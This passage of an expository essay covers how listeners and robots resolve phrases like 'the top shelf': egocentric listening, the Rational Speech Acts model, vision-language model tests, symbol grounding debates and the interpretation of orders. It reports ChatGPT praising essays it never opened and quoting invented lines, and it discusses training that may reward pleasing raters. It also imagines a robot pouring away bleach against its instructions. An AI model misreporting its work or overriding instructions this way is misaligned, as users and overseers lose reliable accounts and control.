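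Participants looked at the hidden slot an average of 1.01 times per trial when it held an object that fitted the phrase, and 0.65 times when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey instead of the candle. The fitting object also delayed their decision by about 1.4 seconds comparing means, or 0.7 seconds comparing medians. They reached for it in 23% of the trials where it was present. Usually they moved it, but in 6% of trials they stopped themselves first. Nobody reached for the hidden object in the control trials.

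Losing track of which slots the director could see into probably doesn't fully explain participants' errors. In a second experiment by Keysar and colleagues, 40 new participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves, and they still reached for the hidden object in 20% of the trials where it fitted the director's instruction.

Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners are sometimes *egocentric*, meaning that they first look for whatever fits the phrase from their own position, then use what they know about the speaker to correct themselves. They do not claim that listeners ignore the speaker's view. In the five seconds before the instruction, participants looked more at shared objects than at those hidden from the speaker, as if preparing to choose among the shared ones. The data fit both a theory in which common ground plays no part at first and one in which it makes hidden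 objects less likely candidates without excluding them.

The design somewhat favours the first theory, because the hidden candle was the smallest of all and listeners had to pass over this better match to pick the right one. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) used hidden objects that fitted the description only as well as the shared one. Their listeners preferred the shared object from early on but still gave the hidden one some attention, so shared context seems to act as a partial constraint.

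Other replies concern what kind of mistake this is. Paula Rubio-Fernández asked in 2017 whether the task tests reasoning about other minds or only the ability to ignore some of the objects. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2010 in which adults made more errors when they followed a director than when they followed a plain rule that excluded the same objects. If the only difficulty were ignoring objects, the two should have been equally hard, so taking account of the director seems to add to the difficulty.

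Rubio-Fernández also pointed out that speakers can refer to things they can't currently see. The father might have his back to the bookcase and still mean its top shelf, because he put it up himself. Reaching for the hidden candle was a mistake in Keysar's game because the procedure made clear that only objects visible to both participants were in play, but in a kitchen, what the speaker knows about matters more than what he can see.

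### A model that does the sum

Grice described the listener's reasoning in words. The *Rational Speech Acts* (RSA) model turns it into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe it as three layers, each reasoning about the one below. The *literal listener* knows only what the words mean. The *speaker* picks words by working out what a literal listener would make of them. The *pragmatic listener* hears the words and works out what would have led such a speaker to choose them. For an utterance u and a possible referent s:

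Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Here ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the words fit the referent and 0 if they don't. P(s) is the *prior*, the probability that the pragmatic listener gives each referent before anyone speaks. The literal listener instead treats every referent that fits the words as equally likely. The cost term represents the effort of saying u, and α, the speaker's "rationality," sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better phrase. ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1.

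Take two candidate shelves, the cabinet's highest at 200 cm and the bookcase's highest at 215 cm, and two things the father could say. "The top shelf" fits both, since the words leave the contextual domain open. "The top bookcase shelf" fits only the one at 215 cm. With equal priors, no costs and α = 1, the model gives:

| | Cabinet, 200 cm | Bookcase, 215 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on hearing "the top shelf" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
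| Literal listener, on hearing "the top bookcase shelf" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker who means this shelf says "the top shelf" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker who means this shelf says "the top bookcase shelf" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "the top shelf" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A father who means the bookcase can say "the top shelf", which gives a literal listener a 50% chance of finding it, or use another phrase that makes it certain. He therefore uses the better phrase twice as often, and says "the top shelf" only 1/3 of the time. A father who means the cabinet always says "the top shelf", because it's the only phrase he has. The phrase is thus three times as likely to come from someone who means the cabinet, so the pragmatic listener assigns 75% to the cabinet and 25% to the bookcase. The inference is stronger when the speaker chooses the better phrase more consistently, and with α = 4 the cabinet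 gets 94%.

The speaker's rule favors phrases that are true, informative and easy to say, which Scontras and colleagues match to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The basic version has no counterpart to the maxim of Relation, but extended versions add a question that the speaker is trying to answer. If the father's question is only whether the toddler can get at the bleach, the answer is the same for both shelves. The extra word "bookcase" then gains him nothing, and the model returns to a probability of 50% for each shelf, which does no harm because either shelf would serve his purpose.

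### What the 75% depends on

The figure of 75% is quite fragile. It depends on assumptions about what the father could have said, what he probably wanted and what he knows, and each of these can change the answer:

| Assumption | Cabinet | Bookcase |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 25% |
| The father could also say "the top cabinet shelf" | 50% | 50% |
| The prior probability of the bookcase is 90% | 25% | 75% |
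| There is an even chance that he doesn't know about the bookcase | 90% | 10% |
| He certainly doesn't know about the bookcase | 100% | 0% |

The second row quantifies the weakness in the Gricean argument. Once the father has a precise phrase for either shelf, he has equally good reason to avoid "the top shelf" whichever one he means, so the listener can't infer from it which shelf he means. The original 75% came entirely from giving him a precise phrase for the bookcase and none for the cabinet. A modeller could defend that choice if, say, the cabinet is so obviously the place for cleaning products that nobody would bother to name it, but then the modeller has assumed the answer instead of deriving it.

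Scontras and colleagues say that choosing the alternatives is an open problem for theories of this kind. Many experiments avoid it by letting participants choose only among a few words, but a speaker in a kitchen has no such list. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) tries using a language model to propose the alternatives. Simple prompts produced proposals that were good enough for the calculation. Language models did less well at evaluating expressions, though they handled intuitive judgements better than theoretical ones.

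The prior matters just as much. If the father is standing at the bookcase with the bottle in his hand, the robot might assign the bookcase a 90% probability before he speaks. His choice of words is still evidence against the bookcase and lowers that probability to 75%. Most of what people would call context, including any guess about his goal, enters the model through the prior, and the formulas don't specify how to obtain it.

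In the last two rows, the robot takes into account that the father doesn't know the bookcase exists. He can't mean its top shelf, and "the top shelf" is all he needs to say. The bookcase's probability therefore drops from 25% to zero. Adding "the top cabinet shelf" to his options makes no difference, since he has only one shelf to talk about. A robot that ran the calculation using its own knowledge instead of his would give the hidden candle a 25% probability.

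If the robot isn't sure whether the father knows about the bookcase, it has to average over both possibilities, and it can then learn from his words what he knows as well as which shelf he means. If it starts with a 50% chance that he doesn't know about the bookcase, hearing "the top shelf" raises that chance to 60%, because a man who knew about it would sometimes have been more specific. Scontras and colleagues give a similar example. Someone who says "John ate some of the pizza" after looking into the box probably means that John left some, but someone who has seen only a plate of crumbs may not know whether he did.

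The same approach can handle a case that the basic model gets wrong. When the father mistakes the 170 cm shelf for the top one, his words are false of that shelf, so the basic model gives it a probability of zero, however strong the prior in its favor. If the robot models what the father *believes* is in the cabinet, the words do fit the 170 cm shelf, and it becomes the obvious choice. The robot has to know about his mistake first.

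### Language models in reference games

Researchers have now tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on versions of all these tasks. The results depend a lot on what context the model gets and how researchers prompt it for an answer.

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models, the largest being Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, on transcripts of human tangram games. The models read a description and had to pick the matching figure from 12, so a random guess would be right 8% of the time. Without the earlier conversation, the models did only slightly better than that, while people new to the transcripts did fairly well from the start. The models' accuracy rose to about 80% when they had seen the same group's earlier rounds, but only to between 30% and 50% when the rounds came from other groups.

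The models pick up a group's private vocabulary, but they need to have seen it applied to the same figure. When the researchers removed earlier trials with that figure, accuracy stayed low. The models may therefore be doing little more than looking up an earlier description. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models saw the correct answer to each earlier trial, while the people learned only whether they had been right. The models and the people also didn't reliably have trouble with the same figures.

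Models also have to produce referring phrases, for instance when a robot asks "Do you mean this one?" *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models' phrases tend to include unnecessary detail and still often fail to single out the object, violating the maxim of Quantity by saying both too much and too little. In the same work, a model was trained on estimates of where a listener would look while hearing each word. After this training, human listeners found the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 75.2%, and the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0.

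Several groups have adapted Keysar's grid. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) keeps the 4 × 4 layout, with requests such as "select the smallest star". *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) instead uses blocks on a table, and the model must say both which blocks the director can see and which one to move. A model that answers the visibility question correctly but then moves the block hidden from the director appears to identify what the director can see without using it to interpret the instruction.

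Guo and colleagues tested that interpretation in October 2026 on ten models, including several from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. In each of their 160 scenes, a partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". When the prompt asked only which block the model would move, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. That is lower than the roughly 20% for Keysar's human listeners, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. When the prompt also asked which blocks the director could see, all six models chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered the added question correctly. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested only with the added question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

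Guo and colleagues draw on Grice for a possible explanation. People don't normally ask for the same information twice, so after a question about the director's view, a question about the model's own move can seem to be about something else, namely the largest block from the model's position. A change in wording supports this explanation, as hidden-block choices fell by 12 to 76 points when the prompt asked which block the director *wants* the model to move. In its written reasoning, the open model Qwen3.8-27B also took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of cases when the prompt included the visibility question, compared with 12% without it.

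It isn't clear how far this generalises. Guo and colleagues found no detectable effect on two of the models, and they report that in an earlier design by Zhang and colleagues the same sort of question raised the average rate of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. They can't say which difference between the designs reversed the effect. Rubio-Fernández's objection could also apply to these scenes, because the basic prompt said what the director could see but not what he knew about.

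Adding one sentence to fill that gap mostly solved the problem. It said that the director doesn't know about the blocks he can't see, so his words refer only to blocks he can. The six GPT models and Qwen then chose the hidden block in at most 7.9% of replies, but the GPT models still picked the intended block only between 53% and 96% of the time. In most of their remaining errors, they chose a block that the director could see and that had the highest number painted on it, which is another possible meaning of "largest".

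## The grounding problem, or how words come to be about things

The tests with blocks and candles measure which block a listener will choose, on the assumption that the word "block" is about blocks. Nobody would question that assumption for a babysitter, but some philosophers and linguists question it for a computer that has learned its words from text. The grounding problem is whether a word such as "shelf" is about anything when the computer uses it, or only seems to be to the people who read its output.

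### Three uses of one word

Researchers use "grounding" for at least three things. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, meant the connection between a symbol and whatever it is about. A robot's internal symbol SHELF is grounded in this sense if it stands for shelves because of facts about the robot, and would do so even if no programmer read it that way. Clark and Brennan meant the process by which two people make sure they have understood each other. Roboticists often mean object identification, such as matching the words "the top shelf" to a particular board in the camera image.

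These can occur separately. Two people can agree over the phone which shelf to buy although neither has one in view. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed orders such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. It was good at object identification, but Winograd had specified in its code what "red" and "block" corresponded to. Harnad wanted a link between words and objects that didn't depend on a programmer.

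In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses of "grounding". One is "referential grounding", the connection between a representation and the world. The others are conversational grounding and the links between a word and sensory images, other words, or database entries. In their view, only referential grounding bears on whether a computer's words mean anything in themselves, because the other four connect one representation to another. Here, "symbol grounding" means referential grounding.

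### The dictionary with no way out

Harnad was arguing against the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, as in a computer program. He defined a symbol system strictly, as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules are also made of tokens, and they take account only of shape. The whole system must also be interpretable as being about something. A thermostat doesn't qualify. People can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule isn't written anywhere inside it.

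His argument has five steps:

1. A symbol system handles its tokens by their shape alone.
2. Somebody could do all of this handling correctly without knowing what any token means.
3. So whatever meaning the tokens have comes from the people who interpret them, just as the meaning of the words in a book comes from people.
4. The meanings in a person's head don't depend on an outside interpreter.
5. So thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols.

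Harnad took the second step from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle supposed that a program could answer questions in Chinese so well that nobody could tell it from a Chinese speaker. He then imagined running the program by hand in a room, matching the shapes of the characters against a rulebook and passing out replies. He knew no Chinese, so he would give the right answers without understanding them. He concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand them either.

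*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) notes that everyone agrees the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but that people disagree about the whole system. Some critics hold that the person and the rulebooks together understand Chinese (the "systems reply"), and others that the system would understand if engineers added cameras and microphones (the "robot reply"). Searle rejected both, since the signals from a camera would reach him as more symbols he couldn't read. The paper concludes only that, given the Chinese Room, anyone who thinks such a system can understand has to explain how.

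Harnad's question was narrower than Searle's. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, Searle asked about understanding, never explained what he meant by it, and aimed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad asked only how symbols could have meaning of their own. He thought this question had an answer and that neural networks would be part of it.

Harnad's own illustration was a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would struggle but might succeed. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, helped by a first language and knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a *first* language would look up one string of shapes, find other strings, look those up, and never get beyond them. An English dictionary would do the same to a reader with no language, who might go from "shelf"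 to "board" to "plank" to "timber" without learning what a shelf is. Harnad added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more use than the dictionary.

Readers can learn new words from a dictionary because they already know some of the words in its definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graphs to study how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions. It assumes that the reader learned those first words some other way, most likely by identifying the things they name.

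In another footnote, Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general. If a symbol system does everything its builders want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything in themselves. He did suspect that robots would work better with grounded symbols, and he blamed missing grounding for the absurd mistakes that programs of his day made. A program might describe a scene sensibly, then turn out not to "know" that a phone is still there after its owner hangs up and leaves the room. This diagnosis looks weaker now that models trained only on text can answer commonsense questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023.

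### Building words up from the senses

Harnad's remedy starts with *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. A system can judge how alike two horses look by laying one icon over another. But icons of horses blend gradually into icons of mules and donkeys, so the system can't use them to identify which animals are horses. For that it needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. The system then connects the name "horse" to the resulting detector.

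Once some names are grounded in this way, they can be combined to ground others. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". A person who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra from this description the first time they saw one. Similarly, a robot that can recognise steps and hinges could find the folding step in the hall the first time someone mentioned it. Harnad counts a system's meanings as its own if it meets the definition of a symbol system and can also tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admitted that this wouldn't guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning.

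The main objection, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that Harnad's remedy connects the word "horse" to a sensory representation without explaining why that representation is about horses. Resemblance alone doesn't explain this. Harnad himself wrote that an icon doesn't mean its object any more than the image in a camera does.

One thought experiment involves a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its owner perceives and does from birth. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of each. The network's word "football" would have rich links to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But the network has only learned to predict how other people's recordings continue, much as a language model predicts how text continues. If predicting text can't connect a word to the world, it's hard to see why predicting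 recordings would.

This objection is only partly fair to Harnad, because he didn't rely on resemblance. He said that the connection between a detector and its objects is causal and comes from a history of dealing with those objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière end up requiring much the same two things. The main thing missing from Harnad's sketch is an account of error.

### Causes, histories and mistakes

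Suppose the robot's shelf detector also responds to the window ledge. It seems natural to say that the detector is about shelves and that its response to the ledge is an error. But if a detector is about whatever sets it off, this one is about both shelves and ledges, and its response to the ledge is correct. Representation must allow for error, so what sets a detector off can't be enough to determine what it is about.

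Most philosophers who explain meaning by causes therefore add two conditions, which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise. First, something has to *use* the causal link. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it doesn't represent fire until a creature uses it to find out about fires. Second, the representation needs a function acquired through natural selection or learning, because a function sets a standard for failure. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for doing so, and they misrepresent when they fire without an edge. If an engineer trained the robot's detector and corrected it whenever it marked a ledge, marking a ledge is a mistake by the standard of that training.

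There is also a causal theory of how names in a public language refer. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people can refer to somebody they have never met because the name reached them through a chain of speakers. Each speaker picks up the name from another and, Kripke thought, must intend to use it for the same person. This requirement of intention causes much of the difficulty philosophers have in applying the theory to machines.

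### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a case against language models that recalls Harnad's dictionary. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable, which an octopus taps. The octopus knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it's good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Its replies may look right, but it has never come across a coconut, and it knows "coconut" only as a signal that tends to occur near certain others.

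The argument behind the story depends on Bender and Koller's distinction between *form*, the observable marks and sounds of a language, and *meaning*, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions that people use them to express. A language model's training data contains only form. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it, so the model can't learn meaning. The argument concerns conversation as well as symbol grounding, because the octopus has no access to the castaways' intentions or to coconuts.

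Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away, for instance if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. So the testable part of the argument now looks weak. The claim about meaning is unaffected, since good answers are still only form under Bender and Koller's definition.

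This definition of meaning can be challenged. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects it with the distinction between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A model might learn what "shelf" means in English without intending to tell anybody anything. An argument that defines all meaning by intentions rules out this possibility from the start.

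### A theorem about a hidden number

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what programs do by reading code. One reason to think it could is that code contains tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3; assert x == 3" expects the assertion to hold, so the assertion gives a clue to what the equals sign does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues.

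The learner can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of queries, it must turn each expression into a representation. A separate procedure then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions are equal in some context, without querying the oracle again. If the procedure is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language.

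Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and uses the position of the first one that the oracle marks as equal to it. "2+6" and "8" then get the same number, and the comparison procedure only checks whether two numbers match.

Learning meaning from a finite number of questions is impossible for a class of languages that Merrill and colleagues built from Python. Each language has a hidden number M, which may be infinite, and its programs print whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "true". M could be 1,001 or infinite, and since the answers are the same in both cases, the learner has to represent both languages in the same way. But at n = 1,001 the comparison is false in the first language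 and true in the second. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops asking, because M could be the next number or infinite.

The proof is sound, but it gives Bender and Koller only limited support. Merrill and colleagues note that if n had an upper limit, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of a million, that takes about 20 questions. Their definition of emulation also allows no errors, and they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. A person who ran the programs a thousand times before the test would have the same evidence as the learner and would fail in the same way, so the difficulty is not specific to text.

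Emulation is also not enough for reference. A system could learn that "the top shelf" and "the highest shelf" always have the same value and still be unable to tell a shelf from a sponge. In this formal model, the referent of a phrase like "the dog" depends only on the surrounding text, so the model can't account for the father's glance at the cabinet.

### Must a word connect to the world?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that not all meaning requires symbol grounding. They think a word gets much of its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the way the concept behind it relates to other concepts. For example, a shelf holds things, is usually horizontal, and is a kind of furniture. On this view, someone who grasped enough of these relations would understand much of what "shelf" means, and a language model may have learned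 many of them.

Some experiments from that period fit their view. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few colour words with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours. The model then produced good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples. It did something similar with directions such as "left" and "north" in small grids of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grids. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text to relate colour words to each other much as the colours themselves are related.

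Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such findings but deny that structure is enough, because the same structure fits too many things. A network of relations in which A is above B and B is above C fits the three shelves of the cabinet and three floors of a house equally well. A larger network rules out more, but something else still has to make it describe this world rather than another with the same structure. They think words like "and" and "or" may be an exception, since these don't refer to anything and their logical role may be all the meaning they have.

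Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue by contrast that a model's words may refer to things in the world. A model learns the word "shelf" from text by people who used it to talk about shelves. Their argument relies on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In one example, Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has had no contact with Peano, and the one thing she believes about him is false, but she can still use the name to refer to him. If Lucy can do this, a model's word "shelf" may refer to shelves even if the model is ignorant about them.

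*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism doesn't imply this. Lucy may know nothing true about Peano and still intend to talk about him, and perhaps her intention is what connects her to the chain. Kripke's own account includes such an intention. If the objection is right, Mandelkern and Linzen have shown that a speaker can refer without knowledge, but not that anything can refer without intentions.

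### Vectors in place of symbols

Harnad's argument was about systems with explicit rules. Language models instead turn pieces of words into *vectors*, long lists of numbers, and compute with those. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem remains, since a list of numbers is no more connected to a shelf than a symbol is. They call this the vector grounding problem and think some models solve it.

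Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Mandelkern and Linzen, rely on inheritance for the causal link. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned the word from others, some of whom had. The history is harder to supply, because predicting the next word sets a standard of success that involves only language. But developers usually train a chatbot further by having people rank its answers, partly for truthfulness, and adjusting the model towards the answers that rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement fails by a standard that involves the world, as misrepresentation requires.

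Cameras and bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for symbol grounding. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures to captions, has no such standard and so fails their test. SayCan, a 2022 project, joined a language model to a robot to give the model "real-world grounding". The language model breaks "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding an apple and picking it up, and the robot carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's success does not contribute to the model's symbol grounding. SayCan's grounding belongs under object identification. Hill and colleagues (2020) did better by training an agent on its own success in a simulated room. They let it hear "This is a dax" as it looked at an unfamiliar object, then rewarded it for obeying "pick up a dax".

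The ranking is the weak point, because people reward answers that they believe or like, and these aren't always true. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that raters often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user. Training on such rankings might give a model the function of pleasing raters, and then a false but welcome answer would be a success. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a related worry by saying that a system can have the function of being accurate and still often be wrong, like a prey animal that sees predators everywhere. That is true, but it doesn't show that this training gives a model that function.

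### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Stone and Stojnić sort the recent positions by means of three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots produce is meaningful.
- Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, among others, give up the first claim. Stone and Stojnić think this makes it hard to criticise chatbots. They describe an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised work it had not opened, claimed to be reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls these replies false grants that they mean something. A sceptic can still criticise them, but only by saying, rather laboriously, that ChatGPT produced text that readers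 are inclined to take as a false claim.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give up the third claim and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions. Stone and Stojnić object that this does not explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be. Its training favours texts that score well as continuations of a conversation, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts expressing one proposition over texts expressing another.

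Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim, using evidence from people. A speaker who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still produced the word "bat", although he didn't intend to. A doctor who means to remind a child about school but accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm" has still sent the nurse a meaningful instruction. On their account, which word a speaker has produced depends on which entry in his mental vocabulary it came from, and on the chain of use linking that entry to the word's origin. Language models may have something comparable. Training separates the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" from those for "racket" meaning noise, so the model ends up with something like two entries, each with a history in human usage. A wave that happens to trace "Spain" in the sand has no such history.

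This position is attractive because it lets us call a chatbot's sentence true or false without settling whether the chatbot has a mind. But the human examples don't fully support it. The man who says "bat" was trying to say something, and the doctor had a real test in mind, so these cases show only that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended. Someone who thinks meaning depends on speakers' intentions can accept this and still hold that slips are meaningful only because speakers mostly say what they intend. To answer that, Stone and Stojnić have to rely on the history of the words and the workings of the model, which their opponent thinks are not enough.

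There is no sign of a consensus. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (August 2026) still uses Harnad's problem to teach that text is ungrounded. The disagreement is also partly about which question to ask. Stone and Stojnić ask whether the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, produces it. They leave aside whether Claude means anything by it, a question closer to the one Bender and Koller asked about the octopus.

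### Knowing what a shelf is

Even if the robot's word "shelf" is as much about shelves as anyone's, the robot still has to work out which shelf a speaker means, and no theory of symbol grounding provides that information. A babysitter on her first evening has the same problem. She knows what a shelf is, but there are seven in the kitchen. To find the one the father means, she needs to know where he is looking, what he has forgotten and why he wants the bleach moved.

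Conversely, a robot might put the bottle on the right shelf every time using a detector and a list of rules, and Harnad could still maintain that its symbols got their meaning from its engineers. The father has little reason to care about that. He would care if the robot mistook the window ledge for a shelf, but the engineers could correct the mistake with more pictures of ledges, without deciding whether the detector had ever represented anything.

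Orders raise a further difficulty for the argument from training. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a statement is supposed to fit the world, while a goal is met by changing the world to fit it. Their best case for grounding rests on training models to make true statements. A model trained this way might describe all seven shelves correctly, but that alone would not show that it could carry out the father's order as he meant it.

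## What was said, what was meant and what was wanted

An obedient robot could interpret "as he meant it" in at least four ways. It could follow the father's literal words, his speaker meaning (what he was trying to get across), his purpose, or what he would want if he knew more about the kitchen. In most errands all four lead to the same result, and the results differ mainly when the speaker is missing a fact.

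Suppose the robot has a longer arm and can reach every shelf. The father means the cabinet's top shelf, at 200 cm, because he wants the bleach away from the toddler. In one version of the scene, he doesn't know that this shelf has come loose from its brackets. In another, the shelf is sound, but he doesn't know that it holds the toddler's cups.

| The robot follows | The 200 cm shelf is loose | The 200 cm shelf holds the cups |
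|---|---|---|
| The literal words, with the room as the domain | 215 cm | 215 cm |
| The speaker meaning | 200 cm | 200 cm |
| The purpose of keeping the bleach out of reach | 170 or 215 cm | 170, 200 or 215 cm |
| What he would want if he knew | 170 or 215 cm, and a warning about the shelf | 170 or 215 cm, or 200 cm once the cups are somewhere else |

The robot that best understood the father's words puts the bottle on a shelf that may fall, while the one that took them literally avoids the danger by luck. A robot that followed his purpose would avoid the loose shelf, but it could still put a leaky bottle next to the cups if it described that purpose too narrowly. "Keep the bleach out of his reach" allows this, while "keep him from swallowing bleach" rules it out, and the father probably never chose between the two descriptions.

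The fourth standard depends on how much more we imagine the father knowing. If he knew about the brackets, he would pick another shelf. If he had read everything ever written about household poisonings, he might not keep bleach in the house at all, and a robot acting on that would pour it down the drain, which few people would call obedience.

### The hamburger and the soup meat

In *Literal meaning*, John Searle (1978) argued that literal words never settle by themselves what counts as obeying them. He imagined a customer who orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, and receives one that is a mile wide or encased in plastic that only a jackhammer could open. The customer could add "and not in plastic", but then the hamburger might come in concrete. In a later version with a steak, Searle takes for granted that nobody will stuff it into his pockets or deliver it to his house,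 and he sees no limit to the possible misreadings.

Searle holds that the waiter has not obeyed the order, although the customer was speaking literally. He concluded that a sentence's meaning determines what would satisfy it only against a background of assumptions and practices, which can't all be written into the meaning. Defenders of literal meaning can reply that the hamburger in plastic does satisfy the words, and that the customer's complaint is about what he meant. The disagreement matters for a theory of meaning but makes little difference to the robot, since on both accounts something other than the words has to rule out the plastic.

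More than a century earlier, the jurist Francis Lieber had used a more ordinary errand, in which a housekeeper gives a servant some money and tells him to fetch some soup meat. Lieber lists eight things the servant has to work out. He should go soon, use the money for the meat, and choose the kind of cut the household uses for soup. He should get the best he can at a fair price, from the usual butcher or a stall nearby, and bring back the change. He must not add anything harmful to the meat, which is for the family, not for him. Lieber thought the housekeeper would have gained nothing by listing all eight, because each would have needed further explanation.

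Lawyers have tried to leave nothing to context. After a boiler explosion on a Thames steamboat killed Andrew Brown in 1838, the inquest jury's finding repeated "then and there" in almost every clause. The Court of Queen's Bench still held it defective, because it gave a date for Brown's presence on board but not for the explosion, and because the judges thought "instantly died" could cover a death the next day.

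Searle's hamburger example shows why a list of exclusions can't be completed, because he picked mishaps that nobody would think of excluding. Lieber picked points that any servant in the house would know, so his soup meat example shows why a competent listener doesn't usually need such a list. Eskridge (1995) writes in *Fetch Some Soupmeat* that the order seems straightforward because the housekeeper and servant share the same assumptions, and because these turn out to be true as the servant carries it out. In the loose shelf example, the father falsely assumed that the shelf would hold, and a babysitter would have assumed the same until she touched it.

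One objection is that Searle overstates the gap. Ordering a meal is an established practice that includes plates, ordinary portions and edible food, so someone who knows the practice doesn't need to be told what to rule out. A learner can pick up the practice from examples, as a language model may have done from millions of descriptions of meals.

This seems largely right about restaurants, and it explains how people manage with incomplete instructions. But much of Lieber's list depends on how one household does things, and a servant on his first day wouldn't know which butcher the household usually uses. Established practice also doesn't cover new situations. If a toddler's cups are on the shelf where the bleach should go, a household robot has no custom to follow, so it has to reason from the purpose of the instruction or go back and ask the father.

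### From instructions to values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things that an AI system could aim at:

- *Instructions*: it does what the father tells it to do.
- *Expressed intentions*: it does what he intends it to do, so the bleach goes in the cabinet.
- *Revealed preferences*: it does what his behaviour shows he prefers. If he has kept bleach under the sink for years, that may mean under the sink.
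- *Informed preferences*: it does what he would want if he were rational and informed.
- *Interests*: it does what is objectively best for him, even if he would refuse it.
- *Values*: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

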